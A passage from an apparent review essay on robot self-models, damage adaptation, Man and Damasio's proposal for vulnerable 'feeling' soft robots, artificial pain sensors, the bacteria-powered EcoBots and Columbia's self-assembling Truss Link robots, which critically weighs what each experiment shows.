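The map prepared in advance also limits the method. In a separate experiment, an arm with eight joints had to reach a bin after 14 different kinds of damage. It succeeded in every trial for 12 of them, but in only 60 and 80 per cent of trials for the other two, because the movements it needed were not in the map. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts methods that adapt the controller, which often depend on the damaged robot still resembling the simulation, with methods that relearn the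 self-model, which need more data but can handle very large changes.

Zhang's *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) proposes a benchmark that removes the advantage of preparation. Each search method gets the same ordinary gait, no map, and nine trials on a damaged soft robot, which is reset before each trial. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) also presents a method that needs no prior training, for robots that have partly or completely lost the use of some legs.

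### Learning the body from cameras

Lipson's group, by then at Columbia University, returned to self-models with a method that makes far fewer assumptions about the body. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) put a robot arm in view of five depth cameras and moved it at random into 7,888 positions over about 17 hours. A neural network learned to estimate the distance from any point in space to the arm's surface, given the arm's joint angles. A distance of zero means the point is on the surface.

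The robot could use the network to check a movement for collisions before making it. The predicted shape was accurate to about one per cent of the workspace. In 100 simulated tasks that required the arm to reach past a block, the planner found 95 paths that were predicted to be collision-free, and 92 of them were.

Chen and colleagues then made two changes to the real arm. They unplugged a motor, which left one joint stuck at 90 degrees, and in another test they attached a plastic stick to the end. After each change, the predicted shape suddenly differed more from what the cameras recorded. To identify the cause, the program searched for the joint angles that would best explain the images. If one joint seemed to stay at 90 degrees whatever the command, its motor was broken. If all the angles matched the commands, the shape of the arm must have changed. After 50 new observations and about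 eight minutes of further training, the model matched the altered arm.

"Recovery" here means the model became accurate again. The tests did not measure how well the arm performed its tasks afterwards. The program also had to distinguish only two kinds of change, which never occurred together.

Later systems need less equipment. The arms in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) learned their shape from video of their own random movements. The humanoid in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) first has to work out which of several bodies in view is its own. According to the survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), it does this by finding the body that moves when it issues a command. It then builds a three-dimensional model of that body and uses it to reach for things and imitate a person's movements. The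 model covers shape but not forces, so the robot needed external support to stay up while it imitated.

### Recovery without concern

These robots adapted to damage without repairing it, although some soft materials can close their own cuts. The broken leg or motor stayed broken, and the program changed a gait or a model to suit it. An injured animal does something similar when it learns to limp, and it presumably minds being injured.

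Cully and colleagues compare their damaged robot to an injured animal learning which limp minimises pain, but the robot's objective was to cover as much ground as possible in five seconds. The program would have chosen the fastest gait even if it ground the stump of a broken leg against the floor, whereas an animal in pain often slows down to spare the limb. The same search also found fast gaits for the intact robot and for simulated robots on slopes, so for this program losing a leg is the same kind of problem as walking on a slope. A robot whose task was to stand still could lose a leg without lowering its score, provided it didn't tip over.

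In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the stick extended the arm's reach, which would be useful for many tasks, while the unplugged motor disabled a joint. Both changes triggered the same alarm because the program measured surprise rather than harm. It could tell them apart afterwards, but nothing in it made one worse than the other.

The loss of speed mattered only as a measurement. Koos and colleagues found that local search sometimes settled on gaits that made the onboard camera system greatly overestimate the distance covered. The search had increased the estimated distance, as it was set up to do, but the robot had not gone that far.

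Cully and colleagues did worry about damaging their machines. When they tested ordinary statistical search on the robotic arm, its random movements often made the arm hit itself, and hundreds of collisions would have worn out the gearboxes. To save money, they first checked every movement in simulation and gave a bad score to those that caused collisions. Without this check, the search would have continued despite the wear.

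These robots recovered without any term for wear or further damage in their objective, so recovery from damage is not in itself evidence that a machine is concerned about its body, let alone that it feels the damage. The fall in speed could be called pain if pain is whatever makes a creature change its behaviour after an injury, as Ashby's functional definition suggests. But pain in animals also makes them rest, guard the wound and avoid what caused it, even when this slows them down. Engineers could bring a robot's behaviour closer to an animal's by adding wear or further damage to its objective.

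### What the word "self-aware" adds

Researchers have described self-models in bolder terms than damage recovery requires. In 2006, Bongard and his colleagues suggested that machines might need to explore their own bodies to reach higher levels of cognition, though they doubted that animals keep explicit models like their robot's. Lipson told Science News that cognitive scientists might use the robot to study whether people and animals represent their bodies abstractly. Chen and colleagues call their robot arm's planning "self-aware" and compare it with people's ability to imagine whether they would fit through a narrow gap.

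There is a reasonable case for the word if it means only that a machine has usable information about itself. The arm can predict where its elbow would be in a position it has never taken. The humanoid that picks out its own body does something that Walter's tortoise could not do in front of a mirror, because it checks what it sees against its own commands. (Another robot that copied its movements exactly would presumably confuse it.)

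The term "self-model" means only that the model represents the robot's own body. Chen and colleagues' network would learn a different arm equally well, in the same way, if it were given that arm's joint angles and images. The model is useful for planning because it is connected to the robot's own motors, but that connection does not make the robot aware that it has a body or a model.

Lipson's group makes the most ambitious recent claim in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson, 2026). The researchers trained simulated robots with no separate self-model. The networks controlling the legged robots learned to walk, turn on the spot and hop, in repeated cycles. The researchers then grouped neurons whose activity rose and fell together. The largest group changed less than the rest of the network when the robot switched behaviours. This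 division was much weaker in robots that only walked.

They also tested whether the stable group mattered. Keeping it fixed while the robot learned a new behaviour did less harm than fixing the same number of other neurons, but damaging it did more harm than damaging that many others. They call the group a minimal "self", meaning what persists through change in the same body, and deny that it amounts to self-reflective awareness or consciousness.

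The experiments are good evidence of a reusable core in these networks, but it is less clear that the core represents the robot. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues argue that the agent is the only thing all the tasks have in common, but the simulated physics was also the same in every task. The stable neurons may therefore encode how things fall and slide as much as they encode the robot's legs. Changing the body while keeping the physics fixed, and then the reverse, would help separate the two. The definition is also so broad that a car's chassis would meet it, since the chassis stays the same on every journey and the car drives worse if it is damaged.

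## The proposal to build feeling machines from soft materials

In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, neuroscientists at the University of Southern California, proposed robots that could really be harmed and would sense it happening. In their *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper, *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, they wanted to start with the robot's body rather than add a damage term to its objective function. The paper does not report building such a robot.

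### From mortality to feeling

The argument starts with living things, which must keep their temperature and chemical balances within narrow limits or die. An organism's actions therefore affect its survival, even if no one has given it a task. Damasio thinks some organisms use feelings to keep track of whether they are within these limits. In a lecture summarised in HSE University's *What Can Make Robots More Human-like?*, he defined feelings as mental experiences of body states that follow from homeostatic regulation, and gave hunger, thirst, pain and fatigue as examples. Because these experiences are conscious, the organism can act on them deliberately as well as by reflex.

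Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that people normally keep a robot connected, powered and at a comfortable temperature. Because the robot doesn't have to look after itself, it has no use for a signal that something needs repair. If its body could fail, and if it represented its own condition in a way that guided its behaviour, it might have what Man and Damasio call the "artificial equivalent of feeling". They expected such a robot to discover its basic goals for itself. They also expected it to be more intelligent, because a robot "concerned with its own survival" might solve problems that its designers had not foreseen.

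A vulnerable robot would plausibly need a signal of its condition, but the signal might not be felt. People would die if their kidneys stopped regulating the salt in their blood, yet they don't feel most of this regulation. The phrase "artificial equivalent" also leaves open whether the robot would experience anything or only have a state that serves the same function as a feeling. Man and Damasio begin their discussion of how such a robot would treat people by "assuming a robot already capable of genuine feeling".

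### What soft materials and deep learning would add

A paper cut would not damage a metal robot. Man and Damasio suggest that a soft robot with embedded sensors could detect a cut in its skin before the damage reached the parts inside, and start a repair program. Soft materials would expose the robot to more kinds of harm and give it more detailed information about them.

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, would connect that information with everything else the robot perceives. Such networks can already learn which lip movements go with which speech sounds. Man and Damasio propose using the same ability to connect events outside the robot with changes inside it. For example, after broken glass cut its gripper, a robot might learn to slow down when its camera detected a jagged edge.

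### A network whose mistakes disturb its own learning

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried part of the idea in software in *Need is All You Need*. Their network classifies images from two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Normally an image's content does not affect a network's capacity to learn, but here it can raise or lower the learning rate, which sets how far each example changes the network's connections. The network can adjust its own state in response, but it has to recognise the image correctly to do this well.

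If every digit 3 raises a network's learning rate and every 7 lowers it, a network that recognises a 3 can lower the rate to compensate. If it mistakes the 3 for a 7, it raises the rate further and makes the disturbance worse. The uniselectors in Ashby's homeostat kept working however far a magnet swung, but in this network the disturbance changes the learning rate, which is part of the learning mechanism itself.

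The researchers tested the network under concept shift, in which the labels for images change over time, so that an image once labeled 3 might later be labeled 7. According to the 2024 abstract of *Need is All You Need*, the homeostatic learners adapted better, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. They also coped well when the rate of change varied.

A disturbed learning rate might help a network adapt to changed labels. If an estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the correct value with each example, it takes about seven examples to cover half the distance. If it moves half the way each time, it takes one. A high rate is useful just after the change, but when the labels are stable it makes a network overreact to every unusual example. A network that suddenly starts making mistakes will also regulate its learning rate badly, and if the rate rises as a result,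 the network forgets the old labels sooner.

However, a programmer could get the same benefit without giving the network any needs, by raising the learning rate whenever errors become more frequent. Unless a homeostatic network does better than one using this rule, the experiment is not evidence that vulnerability itself helps. The experiment also does not test the larger proposal, because the network has no body and a programmer can restore its learning rate or load a saved copy at any time. The 2024 abstract appropriately claims only "some homeostatic features" for the network and "some benefits" for vulnerability.

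### Skins that pull away

Engineers have built several of the parts such a robot would need, often for prosthetic limbs or for robots that work near people. Many of these parts are artificial nociceptors, which are sensors that respond only when a stimulus passes a threshold. In animals, nociceptors are nerve cells that respond to stimuli strong enough to cause injury.

*High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations Through Photo-Induced Patterning Thermoelectrics* (2025) describes a robotic arm that responds to heat. The arm's sensor contains a material that produces a voltage when one end is hotter than the other, and a circuit amplifies this voltage. If the amplified voltage exceeds a threshold, it switches on a motor and the arm makes a preset movement.

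*A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli* (2026) describes a sensor with separate pathways for touch and pain. The researchers count pain as starting when the current in the pain pathway passes 3.5 microamps, which happens at a pressure of 12.80 kilopascals. This is about the pressure of a 130-gram weight resting on a square centimetre, which would not hurt a person. They chose the threshold because the component begins to retain a brief trace of the stimulus there, so it marks a change in the component's electrical behaviour and may not be the pressure at which the skin is in danger.

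In December 2025 a team led by Yu Xinge reported a robotic skin that can detect pain and injury. Detecting pain triggers a reflex-like protective response, according to City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025). Earlier robot skins sent their signals to a central processor, which then issued instructions. According to The Debrief, the new skin saves time by identifying dangerous contact itself. It can't heal, so someone has to replace damaged patches, and it can have trouble interpreting several contacts at once.

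*Bio‐Inspired Multi‐Mode Pain‐Perceptual System (MMPPS) with Noxious Stimuli Warning, Damage Localization* (2021) describes how the human nervous system lowers its threshold for pressure after an injury, and presents an electronic skin based on the same principle. The skin warns of harmful stimuli, locates damage and then increases its protection. This is closer to how an animal guards a wound than anything the six-legged robots did after losing a leg.

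Some soft parts can also mend themselves. A soft actuator produces movement by bending or swelling, like a hollow rubber finger inflated with air. If engineers make it from a polymer whose broken bonds can re-form, the two sides of a cut can rejoin, though some polymers need heat to do so. *Self healable neuromorphic memtransistor elements for decentralized sensory signal processing in robotics* (2020) describes artificial nociceptors that contained self-healing materials and made a robotic arm pull away. A self-healing polymer closes a cut by chemistry, whether or not the robot detects the damage, whereas the robot that Man and Damasio imagined would detect the cut and then act to repair it.

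The language in these papers sometimes overstates what the devices do. *A Bioinspired Artificial Injury Response System Based on a Robust Polymer Memristor* (2022) defines pain as a "complex constellation of unpleasant sensory, emotional and cognitive experiences", and then offers an electronic component to mimic it. The component reproduces only a warning signal. Even in people, withdrawal is poor evidence of feeling, because a hand starts to pull away from a hot pan before the person feels the burn.

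### Does vulnerability produce concern?

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) define a body as vulnerable when its internal condition affects its ability to regulate that condition, so that it becomes less able to maintain itself as it deteriorates. This definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word because it excludes objects like a vase, which can break but to which nothing matters.

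Grey Walter's tortoise meets this definition, since a low battery made its hutch harder to find. Bacteria meet it too, but Damasio does not think they feel anything. In a passage that Choe Lab (2023) quotes, he writes that organisms without nervous systems can regulate their lives intelligently but cannot represent what they do or its consequences, and that they appear to be nonconscious. On his account, then, a creature can be at constant risk of death without feeling it, so whether a machine feels must depend on its representation of its condition.

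Damasio has sometimes required little of that representation. In an interview in the Science News article *'Feeling & Knowing' explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*, he says that a computer with something homeostatic that let it sense deviations would be "on the way" to having feelings. A thermostat also senses deviations, so a machine that can do this must still be far from having feelings.

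In his lecture at HSE University, he said that the nerve fibres that carry sight, hearing and touch have an insulating sheath, while those that report on the inside of the body are largely bare, so their signals can leak and affect one another. The barrier that separates the blood from the brain is also missing at certain points along these internal routes, so chemicals in the blood can act on the nervous system directly. The brain therefore receives information about the body's state through tissue that this state also alters.

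If this matters, a battery gauge's reading and the output of most artificial skins are the wrong kind of signal. The homeostatic network comes closer, since what it perceives changes how it learns. Neal and Timmis's artificial hormone, from 2003, similarly scaled every input to the robot's neurons. But the bare fibres might have nothing to do with feeling, and be only an old way to wire a body or one that uses few resources. Damasio acknowledged in the lecture that nobody can fully explain how bodily processes become mental experiences. Without a full explanation, we can't tell which features of the wiring a machine would have to copy.

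The blog SelfAwarePatterns suggests a less biological criterion for feeling. A reader remarked that devices that switch to power saving when their batteries are low already have homeostasis. The blogger replied that this is still mostly a reflex, but that a low battery might count as felt if the machine's predictive models took it into account. Laurencon and colleagues' simulated agent already chose its actions by predicting its own deficits. Few people would say that it felt them, and if it did not, such prediction is not enough for feeling.

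Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body* places Damasio among theorists who think consciousness needs a body, and contrasts them with others who think a sufficiently sophisticated information-processing architecture would be enough. If the second group is right, a machine could feel without a body, though a vulnerable body might help train such an architecture.

### Does the body have to be soft?

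Softness might matter in itself, or it might only be a convenient way to fit a body with many sensors. A rigid machine can also sense its own deterioration in detail. An engineer could cover a metal wing with strain gauges that detect small cracks, and connect them to a controller that flies the aircraft more gently as the cracks grow. The wing would be vulnerable in Yoshida and Man's sense if the cracks also made the aircraft harder to control. Softness adds the possibility of small injuries that a robot could survive and learn from, whereas a rigid part often works perfectly until it breaks.

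A soft skin doesn't necessarily make the robot under it more vulnerable. The University of Cambridge's *Single-material electronic skin gives robots the human touch* describes a flexible, conductive skin that fits over a robotic hand like a glove and detects several kinds of touch with one material. If the glove tore, the robot would lose some information, but its hand could still grip. The makers can also melt the material down. The Hong Kong skin has replaceable patches, so damage to either skin is easy to repair. Easy repair is sensible engineering, but it works against the proposal, which needs a robot that loses something when it is damaged. A robot built partly from living cells would lose more, because the cells can die.

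*Bio-Inspired Internal Representations of Tactile Sensation, Pain, and Damage for Artificial Skin* (2026) focuses instead on the information from the skin, using a method that detects anomalies in its signals. Like the alarm in Chen and colleagues' robot arm, such a detector responds to unusual signals rather than to harm itself, so finer sensing alone would not give the robot a reason to care about being cut.

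### Feeding a hungry partner

Man and Damasio proposed two rules for their robots, to feel good and to feel empathy. They argued that an obligatory link between a robot's feelings and those of others would make it behave ethically. Yoshida and Man tested a simplified version of this link with simulated agents that received a reward when their drive fell.

The simplest test copied an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, had all the food. At each step it either ate or passed food to the other agent, the Partner, which could do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy was either high or low. Without food, high energy had a one-in-ten chance of becoming low at each step, and low energy stayed low. The run ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps.

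The Possessor's own drive was about 0.05 when its energy was high and 3.0 when it was low. Some Possessors could also observe the Partner's energy. For others, the researchers coupled the two agents by adding half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's:

D = own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive

A third group had both the observation and the coupling, and a fourth had neither. Only the Possessors with the coupling learned to keep both agents supplied. Observing the Partner's hunger made no difference on its own.

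If a Possessor with high energy passes the food, it runs a one-in-ten risk of dropping to low energy, which adds about 0.29 to its drive on average. Without coupling, it gains nothing from passing, so it does better to eat, even if it can observe that the Partner is starving. With coupling, feeding a Partner with low energy reduces the Possessor's drive by about 1.5, much more than the risk adds. Feeding a Partner with high energy reduces it by only about 0.15, so the Possessor does better to eat. Possessors with both coupling and observation learned to pass food more often when the Partner's energy was low. Those with only coupling could not tell when the Partner was hungry and gave it more food than it needed.

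This test also bears on whether mortality produces concern. When the Partner starved, the run ended for the Possessor as well, yet Possessors without coupling let the Partner starve. A Possessor that always eats keeps its energy high, so its drive cannot fall further and it earns no more reward. It therefore loses no future reward when the run ends. The agent could "die" without this affecting what it learned, because death was not part of the drive.

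In a later test, both agents could move and collect food, but an agent could not move if its energy fell below −0.7. Random accidents also reduced agents' energy to that level. At the normal rate of loss, a stranded agent had about 300 steps before its energy reached −1 and the run ended. One piece of food was enough to get it moving again. Coupled agents learned to fetch food for a stranded partner.

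Animals cannot read one another's energy levels directly, so Yoshida and Man also gave each agent an outward display, a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The Possessor trained a decoder to work out its own energy from its own display, then applied the decoder to the Partner's display. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived in a small grid where the Possessor had to carry the food to the Partner.

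| What the Possessor had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate of the Partner's energy | 342 | 295 |
| Coupling to that estimate | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

A Partner that began at its set point and never ate would last about 333 steps in this grid, so the Possessors with only an estimate evidently let it starve. Coupling helped even when the decoder was untrained and its estimates were presumably poor. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and have no firm explanation for it.

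The decoder could work on the Partner because the researchers had given both agents the same link between energy and display. A robot and a person would not share such a link, so learning what its own low battery looks like from outside would teach a robot nothing about a tired face. The robot would need another way to find out what people feel.

### Self-preserving machines and people

Man and Damasio recognised that stories about robots often end badly for the people who build them, but they thought that feeling robots would not be dangerous provided, for example, that the robots had empathy. The SelfAwarePatterns blogger was uneasy because the proposal would give machines a survival instinct, and he had never worried much about artificial intelligence precisely because it lacked one.

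In Yoshida and Man's simulation, whether the Possessor feeds itself or the Partner first depends on the weight it gives the Partner's drive. If both agents are low on energy and there is one piece of food, eating it reduces the Possessor's drive by 2.9 and passing it reduces the drive by only 1.5, so the Possessor eats first. It would put the Partner first only if the weight were greater than one. In Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which Science News mentions, a robot may protect itself only when this does not conflict with protecting and obeying people. An obligatory link between feelings does not guarantee that order, because the link can still be weak. The simulated Possessor also had no way to avoid the Partner's display. A robot that could turn its camera away might relieve its shared distress by avoiding people in need, as people sometimes do.

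Damasio has since put the requirement more strongly, saying in Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that an empathic AI must plan and behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". Crable explains that programmers could give an AI internal variables that represent its health, which undesired actions would destabilise and good actions would stabilise. Damasio has a US patent for the idea, though Crable adds that such an AI may be some way off. This version might be safer, but it gives up much of the original argument. In the 2019 proposal, the robot was supposed to discover its goals from what its body needed. If a programmer decides which actions damage the AI's health, the goals are the programmer's, and the health variable only scores how well the AI meets them.

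Others object out of concern for the machines. The writer of SelfAwarePatterns worried about creating a race of slaves, and one of his readers thought that making things that can suffer, for no good reason, might be the most heinous thing humanity could do. *Who Needs Needy Machine Consciousness?* (2023) argues that if feeling comes from homeostasis and soft robotics can supply the body, people may be able to build simple conscious machines fairly soon, but should choose not to. The usual reply is that the research might produce more capable robots, but that requires only regulation. If robots can have regulation without feeling, there is no practical reason to want feeling as well.

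## Robots that digest food or take in new parts

Food gives an animal energy and the material to grow and repair its body. Roboticists have copied these two uses of food in separate machines. A group in Bristol built the EcoBots, which ran on electricity that bacteria produced from food such as dead flies and sewage. Lipson's group at Columbia University built robots that grow by attaching more of the modules they are made of.

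### How bacteria produce a current

The Bristol work began with a robot that hunted slugs. According to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*, the 2000 prototype could find and pick up slugs, but its methane fuel cell would never have supplied enough energy. The group then turned to microbial fuel cells, in which the bacteria that digest the food also generate the current.

A microbial fuel cell has two compartments, separated by a membrane that lets protons through. Bacteria live in one compartment, around an electrode called the anode. As they break down food, they remove electrons from it. Some species attach to the anode and pass the electrons straight to it, while others release chemicals such as sulphide, which carry the electrons there. The electrons then flow through a wire to the other electrode, the cathode, and can drive a motor on the way. Protons cross the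 membrane to the cathode, where they combine with the electrons and oxygen from the air to form water.

EcoBot-I, which the group built around 2003, ran on sugar. It used one synthetic chemical to carry electrons to the anode and another to accept them at the cathode. Both eventually degraded or ran out, and the robot could not replace them from its surroundings. The Engineer reports that the robot also poisoned itself in time with its own by-products. For the next model, the group used a mixture of sewage bacteria, in which some species can feed on the waste of others, and replaced the chemical at the cathode with air.

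### Two metres on eight flies

Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2006), in *Energetically autonomous robots*, describe EcoBot-II as a disc 27 centimetres across, with eight fuel cells around its rim. It weighed 780 grams. For the endurance runs, the researchers put one dead housefly in each cell. They had first run the cells to exhaustion, so that little of the energy could come from what the bacteria had eaten earlier.

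The eight cells produced about 20 microwatts each on average, or 160 in total. This was too little to run the motors continuously, so the robot stored the energy in capacitors. When their charge reached an upper threshold, a circuit released the energy to the motors, two light sensors, a thermometer and a radio. The robot moved a centimetre or two towards a lamp and transmitted the temperature. When the charge fell to a lower threshold, everything switched off until the capacitors had recharged. Like Bryson's latch, the two thresholds kept the robot from switching on and off with every small change in charge.

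The pauses were long because the cells produced so little power. By the paper's figures, each burst used about 0.063 joules, enough to lift the robot about eight millimetres. At 160 microwatts, collecting that much takes six and a half minutes. On a 50-centimetre course with fresh flies, the robot moved about once every nine minutes. In the endurance runs, it covered an average of 2 metres in 11 days, moving about 150 times, or once every hour and three-quarters. The paper also gives an interval of about 14 minutes, which cannot be the average for the whole run. The cells presumably weakened as the bacteria used up the flies.

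Eight flies contain about 700 joules of energy, and the robot received 9.5 joules, or 1.35 per cent. Similar cells on a laboratory bench converted about 16 per cent of the energy in flies.

EcoBot-II also needed help because it could not catch flies or remove waste, and the researchers moistened its cathodes with artificial seawater, usually daily for the first five days. Its movement toward a lamp showed that the flies could power useful work, but the robot was not foraging, because the lamp did not feed it.

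Melhuish and colleagues argue that doing nothing is an important option when such a robot selects an action, because acting now may use energy it needs for a larger task later. EcoBot-II's circuit handled this in the simplest way, by always waiting for the same threshold before acting.

### A gut and a broken pump

Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2010) added feeding and waste removal in *EcoBot-III*. According to The Engineer, the robot moved along a steel track in an enclosed arena, between supplies of liquid food and tap water for the cathodes. It drew the food into an artificial stomach, which stirred it and broke it down with enzymes. A pump then sent the mixture to 48 fuel cells in two tiers. Liquid overflowed from the upper tier into the lower one and then into a trough, which returned it for another pass. Every 24 hours, a second kind of pump, which squeezed a tube in waves as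 a colon does, pushed the undigested sediment into a litter tray.

| | EcoBot-II | EcoBot-III |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Eight dead flies | Sewage sludge |
| Fuel cells | 8 | 48 |
| Power per cell | About 20 microwatts on average | Up to about 50 microwatts |
| Running time | 11 days on average | 7 days |
| Distance | About 18 cm a day | About 21 cm a day |
| Share of food energy used | 1.35% | About 1% |

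The Engineer gives the power of each EcoBot-III cell as 50 watts, but this must be a misprint for microwatts, since 48 cells at 50 watts would produce enough power to boil a kettle. At 50 microwatts each, they would supply at most 2.4 milliwatts. The figure for energy use comes from Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010), which mentions that a rival American project planned to burn plant material instead. Burning extracts more energy from the same food, but microbes can digest a wider range of foods.

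EcoBot-III relied on movement more than EcoBot-II did, because moving brought it to its food and water. For a week it turned food into electricity and used the electricity to get more food, until a pump broke and someone had to intervene. The robot moved along a track, so it did not have to search, and its daily purge of waste seems to have followed a timetable rather than depended on how much waste was inside.

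A later swimming robot was also meant to use energy from its food to search for more. Philamore, Rossiter and colleagues (2015), in *Row-bot*, demonstrated its energy production and movement separately, so they had not yet shown it doing this.

### Bars that join into larger robots

In *Robot metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) focused more on what food contributes to the body. They use "robot metabolism" for growth that meets two conditions. The robot must get no active physical help except from robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy, robots and robot parts.

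Their module, the Truss Link, is a bar that weighs 280 grams and can lengthen from 28 to 43 centimetres. It has two motors, a battery supply and a small computer with a wireless connection. At each end is a magnetic sphere that can turn freely in its holder. When two ends approach each other, the spheres rotate until they attract, so bars can join at many angles. A bar lets go by contracting fully, which pulls the magnet back inside its shell.

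A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six bars grew into a more capable robot in stages:

1. Three bars formed a triangle, and three formed a three-pointed star.
2. The triangle attached itself to the star, forming a flat diamond with a tail.
3. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded up into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces.
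4. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick.

A triangle can steer around obstacles that would stop a single bar. The diamond can get over a ledge 25 millimetres high, and the tetrahedron can topple onto obstacles that the flat shapes could not reach. Adding a seventh bar made the tetrahedron about 66.5 per cent faster down a ten-degree slope. The researchers published speeds in body lengths per step, which convert as follows.

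| Robot | Distance per step | Time per step | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bar | 5.8 cm | 36 s | 9.7 cm a minute |
| Triangle | 1.4 cm | 36 s | 2.3 cm a minute |
| Tetrahedron | 6.6 cm | 36 s | 10.9 cm a minute |
| Tetrahedron with stick | 4.8 cm | 16 s | 18.2 cm a minute |

With the stick, the robot covered less ground per step but took more than twice as many steps. It was also much less consistent and tended to turn away from the slope. Wyder and colleagues had tuned each gait by hand, so a better gait for the plain tetrahedron might have narrowed the gap. They also left out stretches in which a robot got stuck. Growth did not steadily increase speed either. As the table shows, bars that joined into a triangle became able to steer but were about four times slower.

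### Who decided to grow?

In every physical experiment, an operator controlled the bars from a keyboard, either moving them individually or starting a pre-programmed movement such as a crawl. This fits the definition of robot metabolism, which rules out physical help but not remote control. In an announcement from Columbia Engineering, Wyder said that truly autonomous robots must think for themselves as well as sustain themselves physically.

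Folding the diamond into a tetrahedron was the hardest step. It took 37 attempts, during which the researchers moved the obstacle and flattened the carpet while the operator learned to control the robot. The robot first succeeded on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. In another experiment, a tetrahedron with a stick stood over a slot in a platform, reached through the slot and lifted other bars so that they could form a new tetrahedron. Once the researchers had settled on the set-up, this worked in three of ten attempts.

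Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each with random motor commands to find out what the bars might do without an operator. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3 per cent of the runs, partly because the researchers started the bars in positions like those in the physical experiment. No run produced a tetrahedron, but the researchers conclude that more runs would have produced one, and that the bars could therefore grow even if they moved at random.

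The operator's success shows that a suitable sequence of movements exists. But 2,000 failures are compatible with any chance of success below about one in 670 per run, including one too small for anyone ever to see a success. A large homeostat could also find a stable setting eventually, but Ashby saw that this was little use if the search took centuries. The simulated bars also crawled more easily than the real ones, so real bars may do worse in the earlier stages too.

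### Taking in energy, taking in parts and making oneself

A bacterium in an EcoBot breaks down part of a fly and uses some of the energy to join amino acids into proteins. Some of these proteins are the enzymes that will break down the next piece of fly. Others help build the membrane that holds the enzymes together. The bacterium's metabolism makes the components that carry it out, and with enough food the bacterium can make a second one.

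The machine around the bacteria does not use food to rebuild its own parts. Its electrodes, motors and pumps stay as its builders made them until they wear out. When EcoBot-III's pump failed, its digestive system still worked, but the robot could not turn sludge into a new pump.

Melhuish and colleagues borrowed the biologist Stuart Kauffman's definition of an autonomous agent, a self-reproducing system that can perform at least one thermodynamic work cycle, but "without the burden of self-reproduction". Dropping reproduction alone would be reasonable, since a mule cannot reproduce but its body continually makes its own enzymes and replaces many of its cells. But EcoBot-II lacks this self-production as well.

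The robot takes only electrons from its bacteria, and electrons can move its body but cannot renew it. One could reply that the robot and its bacteria form a single system that metabolises. *Energy and metabolism* (2018) points out that the machine stops if the microbes stop producing energy, and that the microbes rely on the machine for food and waste removal. A cow also metabolises while depending on microbes in its stomach to digest grass. Unlike the robot, though, the cow absorbs what its microbes produce into its own cells and uses it to build its body.

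The modular robots, by contrast, can change their bodies, but each part they add is already complete, with its own motors, computer and batteries. An animal that eats another animal's leg digests the muscle and builds its own tissue from the products, whereas a tetrahedron that "consumes" a bar uses it unchanged. The connectors also carry no power, so a freshly charged bar cannot recharge the rest of the robot.

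Wyder and colleagues compare their modules to amino acids, about 20 kinds of which make up an enormous variety of proteins. The comparison is fair in one respect, since living things can also depend on parts made elsewhere. People cannot make all of their amino acids and have to get some from food. But they do make the machinery that assembles amino acids into proteins, and some of that machinery is itself made of proteins assembled this way. The Truss Links can join together, but they cannot make a magnet or a motor. Wyder and colleagues hope to build microscopic modules so that one robot could contain millions of them. This would allow finer repairs, but a factory would still have to make the modules.

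### What these robots could lose

EcoBot-II routinely ran out of charge, about 150 times in a run. Unlike a tortoise with a flat battery, it started again by itself as long as its bacteria were still producing current. The serious danger was that the bacteria would starve, dry out or be poisoned by waste. The robot therefore had something physical at stake, but its circuit responded only to the charge in the capacitors. It regulated its short-term energy supply without any signal of the bacteria's condition, on which its future charge depended.

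The modular robots could lose and replace parts. Wyder and colleagues programmed each bar to let go of its neighbours when its battery ran low, and compared this to the programmed death of cells in an animal. In the demonstration, a tetrahedron attached to a replacement for its walking stick. The old stick then detached and rolled down the slope. The tetrahedron toppled over twice and then picked up the new stick. The exchange took about six minutes.

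This is replacement of a failed part, which none of the damaged robots in Cully's or Bongard's experiments achieved. It is weaker evidence of self-maintenance, because the operator steered the repair. The automatic part of the process, in which a bar lets go, is not homeostasis because it does nothing to restore the bar's charge. The other bars had no sensors that could detect a missing neighbour, so only the operator could have recognised the loss of the walking stick as a problem.

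Neither group tested for affect. The Bristol researchers measured current, distance and temperature, while Wyder and colleagues measured speeds and recorded which shapes the bars formed. To test even for the functional role of hunger, researchers would need to vary the food supply and see whether the robot changed its priorities. EcoBot-II had no priorities to change, so as its flies ran out, it kept heading for the lamp and sending temperature readings, with longer pauses in between.

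## Robots and organisms built from living cells

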